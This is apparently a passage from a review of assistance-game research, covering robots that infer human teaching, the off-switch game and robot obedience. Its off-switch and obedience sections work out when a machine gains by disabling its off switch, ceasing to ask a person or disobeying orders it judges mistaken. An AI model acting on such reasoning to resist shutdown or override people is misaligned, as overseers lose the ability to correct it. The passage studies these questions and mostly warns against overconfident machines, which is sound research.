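The table shows how often simulated pairs made the right dish when there were three ingredients and four recipes. Each row is a kind of human, and each column is the kind of human the robot expected.

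| Actual human | Rational teacher expected | Noisy teacher expected | Rational non-teacher expected | Noisy non-teacher expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Noisy teacher | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Rational non-teacher | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Noisy non-teacher | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The human's behaviour mattered more than the robot's model of it. With a noisy human who did not teach, giving the robot the correct model of her raised the success rate from 36 to 48 per cent. When the noisy human did teach, the success rate was 96 per cent even if the robot wrongly expected her to be rational. Teaching worked less well only with a robot that expected a noisy non-teacher, presumably because it interpreted some of her signals as mistakes.

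An engineer can choose what the robot expects of the human (the column) but not how the human behaves (the row). The figures are probably uncertain by several points. In the third row, the robot with the correct model scored 70 per cent and the one that expected a rational teacher scored 74, although an optimal planner with the correct model should, on average, do at least as well as any other. In a follow-up simulation, some of the humans systematically preferred waiting, the action that can serve as a signal, and pairs still did much better when the human taught.

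Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot study to see whether real people teach in this way. Twelve people, ten of them with a technical background, cooked with a "student" robot that expected teaching and an "observer" robot that did not. The student did only marginally better overall (p = 0.08), but it was clearly better when there were five recipes to tell apart, and ten of the twelve preferred it. The researchers had told participants which robot expected teaching, but many said they had behaved much the same with both, for example by choosing ingredients that would quickly rule out the wrong recipes.

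### Which wrong assumption costs more

Milli and Dragan compare the two possible mistakes in general terms. Write H₀ for a human who simply gets on with the task and H₁ for one who teaches. R₀ is the best robot for H₀, and R₁ is the best robot for H₁. If U is the payoff that a pair shares, then

U(H₁,R₁) ≥ U(H₁,R₀) ≥ U(H₀,R₀) ≥ U(H₀,R₁)

The first step holds because R₁ is the best partner for a teacher, and the last because R₀ is the best partner for a non-teacher. The middle step assumes that teaching does not make things worse with a robot that isn't expecting it. The argument doesn't otherwise require the human to be rational. So a robot that wrongly expects teaching never does better than one that wrongly expects none. The cooking results fit this pattern. A rational teacher succeeded every time with a robot that expected a rational non-teacher, but a rational non-teacher succeeded 74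 per cent of the time with a robot that expected a rational teacher.

The ranking means that R₀ has the better worst case. Whether R₀ also does better on average depends on how many people teach.

Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved around a grid. Reaching the goal earned 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or lost the player 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group also earned whatever a learner scored after seeing their demonstration, and they tended to visit several safe colours or loop over safe tiles to show that they were safe. As the theory predicts, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with the first group than the other robot did with the second. More surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, the robot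 that expected no teaching was slightly more accurate, though not significantly.

In simulations where teachers followed the model exactly, the robot that expected teaching did better, so the fault lay in the model of how people teach. The teaching model described only 70 per cent of the second group better than the ordinary model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a similar mixture of people, the robot that expected teaching fell to 90 per cent accuracy, while the other robot's accuracy barely changed. Even then, the robot that expected teaching was the more accurate of the two, so people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

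A mixture of the two models predicted people's moves much better than either alone, but the robot's inferences did not improve when it used the mixture. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with an example, adapted here to cooking. Of three people who want soup, two begin with tomatoes and one with bread. Of six who want a sandwich, two begin with bread and four with meat. One model matches these proportions exactly. A second matches them for soup but predicts that people who want a sandwich begin with bread two times in three. The first model assigns the nine opening moves four times the probability that the second does. But if the robot starts with even odds and sees someone begin with bread, the odds stay even under the first model, while the second raises the probability of a sandwich to 0.67. Two of the three people who began with bread did want a sandwich, so the second model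 gives the nine true wishes a higher joint probability, 0.148 against 0.125.

The reversal in this example depends on the even starting odds. If the robot started from the true rate, with two people in three wanting a sandwich, the better predictor would also be better at inference, by 0.148 to 0.128. Better predictions would not worsen the inferences of a robot with the right model and the right prior, but a real robot is unlikely to have either.

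### Teaching in a single move

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend robots that expect humans to teach them. Their method uses three hypothetical players. The first is a human who works alone and chooses actions by a softmax rule. The second is a robot that expects such a human. The third is a human who chooses her actions with that robot's likely response in mind. The real robot assumes its partner is the third player, and the method adds no further levels of reasoning.

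Their example is a game of building with blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and human and robot will add one each. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and a tall one needs one at the side and one on top. Someone working alone who wants the wide shape must place her block at the side, but someone who wants the tall shape may start with either. If the robot's prior probability for the wide shape is b, a block at the side raises it to at most

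2b / (1 + b)

however rational the robot takes her to be. At b = 0.2 the limit is 0.33, so the robot puts the next block on top and completes the tall shape. If she had started on top, it would have completed the tall shape too. Whenever b is below a third, she cannot get the wide shape whatever she does.

The third player in the chain breaks the tie. She expects the second player to make occasional mistakes, more often after a block at the side, where it is less sure of the goal, so she prefers to start on top if she wants the tall shape. A robot that expects this concludes from a block at the side that she wants the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in the limit of full rationality, this one round of reasoning solves the game if every goal has its own signals and signalling does not reduce the reward. The computation then grows only in proportion to the number of goals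 times the numbers of actions. The result does not cover the paperclip game, because θ has more possible values than there are actions to signal them.

Their formulas give a rough idea of how rational the human must be for the method to work. With b = 0.2 and β = 1 for the imagined robot, a block at the side raises the probability of the wide shape to 0.71 if the human's β is 5, but only to 0.31 if it is 1. If the imagined robot's β were 10, it would make so few mistakes that starting on top would be worth only 0.0025 more to a human who wanted the tall shape, a difference few people would notice when the finished shape is worth 2.

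Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that, even when its model is wrong, a robot that expects teaching responds more to what people do and so gives them more control. The block game shows what this control is worth. Suppose that a fifth of people want the wide shape and that everyone is fully rational. The pair then completes the right shape this often:

| | Robot expects no teaching | Robot expects teaching |
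|---|---|---|
| Human teaches | 80% | 100% |
| Human just builds | 80% | 60% |

Expecting a lesson works better on average if more than half of people teach. The first robot always fails people who want the wide shape, and they can do nothing about it. The second robot fails people who want the tall shape and start at the side. They could avoid this by learning to start on top, but they would first have to discover the convention. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method by calculation, without human participants.

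Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study how two partners could arrive at a convention by playing many rounds. What the human wants may change from round to round, and the assistant sees only her action and the reward that follows. They prove that the pair's average reward can approach at least 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. If a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share. Progress may be slow, since reducing the guaranteed average shortfall from that level to a tenth of its size takes about 10,000 times as many rounds, or 100 times as many if the two share a code in advance.

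The assistant can use any of a broad class of learning algorithms, but the human has to follow a particular one. In each round she computes a good joint plan based on everything she has wanted so far and plays her part in it. She also has to change plans rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. These requirements are much stronger than noisy rationality, and the paper offers no evidence that people behave this way.

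### Learning the human's part from people

An engineer can also fix a model of the human in advance and train the assistant to be the best partner for that model. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) does this in a version of the building game Minecraft. A human builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the blueprint and the human's next action, then uses these predictions to plan by search.

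The researchers compared eight models of the human. Two had learned by trial and error to build houses for reward, and one of these approximated noisy rationality. Three imitated recordings of five people, who built alone half the time and with an experienced player's help the other half. The last three combined imitation with planning, so the simulated human sought reward but stayed close to what people usually do. This resembles Jarrett and colleagues' proposed penalty for departing from a default, except that the default is learned from data. In the table, prediction error is lower when a model gives more probability to the moves that people made while building alone.

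| Model of the human | Prediction error | House finished after 5 minutes | House finished after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate noisy rationality | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward-seeking with search | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-seeking models built far too fast and predicted people badly. The imitation models predicted people best but fell behind, apparently because small errors accumulated. Imitation with planning came close to people in both speed and behavior, and in simulations it generally produced the most helpful assistants.

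Laidlaw and colleagues then had real people build the same house alone, with this assistant, with one trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human, in random order. People rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with it than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. It therefore inferred more from an action than the immediate effect, as a robot designed to expect teaching would, but it had learned to do so from a model based on recordings of people.

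Participants worked only with an assistant trained on the best of the eight models, so the results don't show how much a more realistic model of the human helped. Participants also had a fixed goal, because they built from a blueprint. Someone who designs a house while building it may break a block to correct a mistake or because they changed their mind, and an assistant that repeats the change along the whole wall would need to distinguish the two.

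## Whether a machine should defer to a person who makes mistakes

The building assistant assumed that a person who broke one of its blocks was right to do so. A machine with a model of human error might instead conclude that the person correcting it is mistaken and that it would help her more by carrying on. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this conclusion is justified if the person corrects the machine by trying to switch it off.

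### Act, stop or ask

Their model is a small assistance game, so the robot wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. It has an action in mind that is worth U to her. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot can act at once, which may involve disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, and she then either allows the action or switches the robot off. Write π(U) for the probability that she allows an action worth U. The gain from waiting is

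Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. The first term is what the human's decision is worth, and the second is the better of acting and stopping without her.

The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.2 on average and stopping is worth 0, so a robot that couldn't ask would act. If it waits and the human always judges correctly, she allows only the good actions, and the average rises to 0.6. If she decides wrongly with probability e, she allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

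0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e

Suppose an action gains 1 if it is good and loses 1 if it is bad, and a robot can either act or wait for a human to allow or block the action. The human decides wrongly with probability e, and a blocked action gains nothing. A robot that is 60 per cent sure the action is good expects 0.2 from acting and 0.6 − e from waiting, so waiting is better only if e is below 0.4. A robot that is 90 per cent sure expects 0.8 from acting and 0.9 − e from waiting, so the limit on e falls to 0.1. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot should defer if the human is wrong less often than the robot's own best guess.

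Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. But if the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human never errs. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

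The robot must also treat the human's decision as evidence about U. If lightning hit the switch half the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would yield an average of only 0.1, half the action's expected value of 0.2, so the robot would do better to disconnect the switch.

### Stopping the machine out of distrust

A person may also stop the robot because she distrusts it, without considering the action. Suppose she does this with probability d and otherwise judges perfectly. She never allows a bad action, and she allows a good one with probability 1 − d, so waiting is worth 0.6(1 − d). This is more than 0.2 as long as d is below two thirds. The robot should therefore accept a much higher rate of stops from distrust than of ordinary misjudgement.

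The two limits differ because a misjudgement can block a good action or let a bad one through, whereas distrust can only block a good one. Both limits fall where a stop would no longer change the robot's decision. At d = 2/3, the probability that the action is good and the person stops it is 0.4, and the probability that it is bad and she stops it is also 0.4, so after a stop the action is equally likely to be good or bad. If d is any lower, a stopped action is more likely to be bad than good, and a robot that aims to satisfy her preferences should prefer to stop.

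The table gives the limits for other cases. A good action is worth 1 throughout.

| What the robot believes | Best choice without asking | Defer if error rate e is below | Defer if distrust rate d is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of good, bad costs 1 | Act (0.2) | 40% | 67% |
| 90% chance of good, bad costs 1 | Act (0.8) | 10% | 11% |
| 90% chance of good, bad costs 5 | Act (0.4) | 36% | 56% |
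| 40% chance of good, bad costs 1 | Stop (0) | 40% | 100% |

In the second row the limits are nearly equal, because there are few bad actions that a person could allow by mistake. In the last row the robot would have stopped anyway, so it loses nothing by asking someone who distrusts it. This analysis treats d as fixed, although trust usually changes with the machine's record.

### How unsure the machine is

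Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analysed a noisily rational human, who allows the action with a probability given by the softmax. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is the slope of π, which measures how much more readily the human allows an action when its value U is slightly higher. C is the event that she overrides what the robot would have done alone. The first term is what the robot gains because her corrections depend on U, and the second is what it would lose if they were unrelated to U.

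Suppose that μ and the human's rationality coefficient β are both 1. If σ is 1, the two terms are 0.178 and 0.303, and waiting loses 0.125. If σ is 2, they are 0.562 and 0.352, and waiting gains 0.210. The human is equally rational in both cases, but the robot should defer only in the second, where it is less sure of its own judgement.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is too unsure of itself makes poor use of what it knows. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and making it more deferential reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

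### Different errors for good and bad actions

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, objected that real beliefs and errors seldom follow a normal distribution and a softmax. They reduce the robot's decision to five numbers, which are the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the probability that the human judges correctly in each of the two cases. Deferring is better than acting if

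P(bad and blocked) × average loss avoided > P(good and blocked) × average gain missed

The condition here follows the theorem's proof, because the theorem as printed has the wrong probability in one term. The condition covers both earlier examples. The person who errs is equally likely to judge good and bad actions correctly, while the distrustful person is always right about bad actions and is right about good ones with probability 1 − d.

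Wängberg and colleagues go too far in saying that these five numbers are enough for any beliefs and any pattern of errors. Their formula multiplies the chance of a correct decision by the average value of the action, which works only if the human's errors are unrelated to how much is at stake. Suppose half of all good actions are worth 1 and half are worth 9, and the human wrongly blocks all the small ones but none of the large ones. By the formula, she secures half of the average value of 5, or 2.5 per good action, but she really secures 4.5. Noisily rational people also make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, so a robot using the five numbers would underrate them and defer too rarely.

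### Learning first and then deciding whether to ask

In both versions of the game, the robot's beliefs are given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the robot learns them instead. The human first sends it some comparisons, for example that a risotto with 6.5 units of butter is better than one with 3.5. The robot uses these to estimate how much she would like any recipe and how far off each estimate might be. It then thinks of a new recipe, and can cook it, keep to her usual one or ask her. She makes random errors in both the comparisons and her final decision.

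The conclusions match those of the original game. An uncertain robot should always ask a perfectly rational human, and a robot with no uncertainty should never ask one who errs. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deferring to a fallible person, but it is not enough, because the robot in the first example was uncertain and still should not have asked someone with an error rate of 50 per cent. Benavoli and colleagues also consider the case where the human loses some utility by answering the robot. In that case, a robot with no uncertainty should not ask even a perfectly rational human. In the first example, a loss of 0.1 would lower the limit on e from 0.4 to 0.3.

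Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 such games with 30 noisy comparisons each. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's tastes never asked her. Three robots that tracked their uncertainty in different ways sometimes asked, and they made similar decisions. The researchers conclude that engineers should not estimate people's preferences with a model that gives no measure of its own uncertainty, such as an ordinary neural network. The simulation illustrates their theorem more than it tests it, because a robot that is certain of a person's tastes and knows that people err has no reason to ask.

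### People who cannot compare their options

A person can look error-prone to a machine without making any mistakes. Suppose café A is better than café B by 2 points on coffee but worse by 2 points on price. The weight Anna puts on coffee varies from day to day, uniformly between 0.4 and 0.7, and she puts the rest on price. She picks A whenever the weight on coffee is above 0.5, which is two days in three. If A were instead better by 0.2 points on both coffee and price, she would pick it every day. At her average weight of 0.55, A is better overall by 0.2 points in both cases, so a machine that assumes a single scale of value would conclude that she makes mistakes in the first case but not in the second.

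*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) derives a general form of this effect, in which the apparent noise grows with the size of the trade-off. A machine that is certain of Anna's average preference would conclude that she is making mistakes and stop asking her. The problem may be common, because people who compare answers for training language models usually have to pick one, even when they find the two incomparable.

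Benavoli and colleagues propose allowing that reply and having the machine learn a separate utility function for each of the person's aims. They prove that if the person is rational, neither acting nor stopping is then better than deferring on every aim at once. This guarantee is weaker than the original because deferring may still not be the best choice. When the options are incomparable, the machine in their model remains undecided.

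### Why a perfect judge may not be enough

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a machine with private information may do best to avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. For example, a machine may have checked that a thousand files are duplicates, while its owner sees only that it is about to delete a thousand files. Given what she knows, she would be right to stop it, and the machine can predict this. The paper also finds that allowing a limited amount of communication between them can make the machine defer less.

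Neth (2025) adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an uncertain machine might not defer if it doesn't value learning, or if it isn't certain that it would learn what people actually want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources of information could disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide whether to act.

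### Orders that the machine has reason to doubt

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who gives a robot a series of orders. In each round, she orders it to take one of several actions, and it takes that action or another one. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features. The person knows the weights but chooses her orders by the softmax, so some of them are mistakes. An obedient robot carries out every order. The alternative is to infer the weights from all the orders so far and take the action that seems best.

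Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee by 1. At β = 1, she orders the wrong drink 27 per cent of the time, and an obedient robot brings it. Another robot starts with even odds on her preferring tea by 1 or coffee by 1. After six orders for tea and three for coffee, she orders coffee again. The robot still assigns a probability of 88 per cent to her preferring tea, so it brings tea.

Milli and colleagues prove that the best such robot, if its model is right, never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that the two behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational. As the robot learns the weights, it comes to obey only the orders that are best for her. The worse her orders are, the more she eventually gains from its disobedience, but the gain takes longer to arrive because bad orders are poor evidence about the weights.

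The guarantee holds only if her errors are random and her preferences stay the same. Systematic errors break it. Suppose the smoker who wants to quit orders cigarettes on five days and on the sixth tells the robot not to bring any. With the same numbers as before, a robot that assumes noisy rationality still puts the odds at 55 to 1 that the smoker prefers to smoke, so it treats the new instruction as a slip and brings the cigarettes. An obedient robot would also have brought them on the first five days, but not on the sixth.

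### When the machine's model is wrong

Milli and colleagues tested two kinds of mistake in the robot's model, one of which was a wrong value of β. This again does no harm if the robot acts on the weights that best fit the orders. It does affect the robot that would be optimal with a correct model, because that robot balances the orders against its prior beliefs and so needs a correct estimate of how much evidence each order provides.

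The robot's mistakes about what the human cares about matter more. Suppose a passenger orders a car to take a longer road because it is beautiful, but the car's model includes only time and cost. No weights that favour speed and economy can explain the order, so the car treats it as an error and takes the motorway. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had obeyed every order. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Extra features give the robot more ways to explain an order, so Milli and colleagues recommend including too many features rather than too few.

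They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders, then checks whether it would have chosen each ordered action after learning from that order alone. A robot with the right features should nearly always have chosen the same action. If it would often have disobeyed, it probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. In simulations, the test helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others. But it can't detect systematic errors like the smoker's. A liking for cigarettes explains an order for cigarettes, so the robot would pass the test and start to disobey.

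Milli and colleagues favour a single best estimate, partly because a robot that uses one obeys the first order at least as often as any other robot that infers the weights. This seems to conflict with the advice against relying on such an estimate, but in their game the human has already given her order when the robot decides what to do. In the off-switch game, the robot must first decide whether to let her speak, and only uncertainty gives it a reason to do so.

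### Whose mistake it was

The case for modelling human error is that a machine without such a model can do no better than the person it serves. It will, for example, hand control to a toddler or bring someone the wrong drink. But a machine with such a model may overestimate human error and override people who were right.

An overconfident machine is especially likely to do this. Suppose only 60 per cent of its proposals are good, but it believes 90 per cent are. A human who judges perfectly stops it 40 per cent of the time. The machine expects her to stop it only 10 per cent of the time, so it attributes the other stops to distrust and calculates that d is one third, since 0.1 + 0.9/3 = 0.4. This is well above the 11 per cent it should tolerate at its level of confidence, so it stops asking her and earns 0.2 per action instead of 0.6. The frequent stops were evidence that its proposals were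 worse than it believed, but its model did not allow for that possibility.

A person may be right to stop the machine even without looking at its proposals. Suppose she can't judge the actions herself but knows that 40 per cent of the machine's past actions went badly, and that a good action is worth 1 to her and a bad one −5. The average action is worth 0.6 − 2 = −1.4, so she should stop all of them. The machine still assigns a 90 per cent probability to each action being good, so it calculates the average value as 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and infers that she is irrational.

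In a single decision, deferring too much can do as much harm as deferring too little. But deferring too little is harder to correct over many decisions, because a machine that has stopped asking gets no more evidence that it misjudged the person. A machine that asks too often can keep comparing her decisions with how things turn out. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now, while their models of people are unreliable.

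Engineers could also exempt the off switch from the calculation. In their later paper, Benavoli and colleagues consider giving the machine a bonus for obeying an instruction to shut down. A fixed bonus may be too small, since four unfinished tasks worth 3 each would outweigh a bonus of 10. They therefore give the instruction lexical priority, so the machine compares its options by compliance first and considers the tasks only to break ties. Under this rule, neither the amount of unfinished work nor the person's estimated error rate justifies ignoring the switch.

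A rule that a machine must shut down on command rests on the assumption that people know whether they want it to shut down, even if they make mistakes about other things. That is reasonable for most adults but not for a toddler. A car with this rule would have to stop for anyone with the authority to instruct it, so its designers would need to decide who has that authority and make sure the car can always stop safely.
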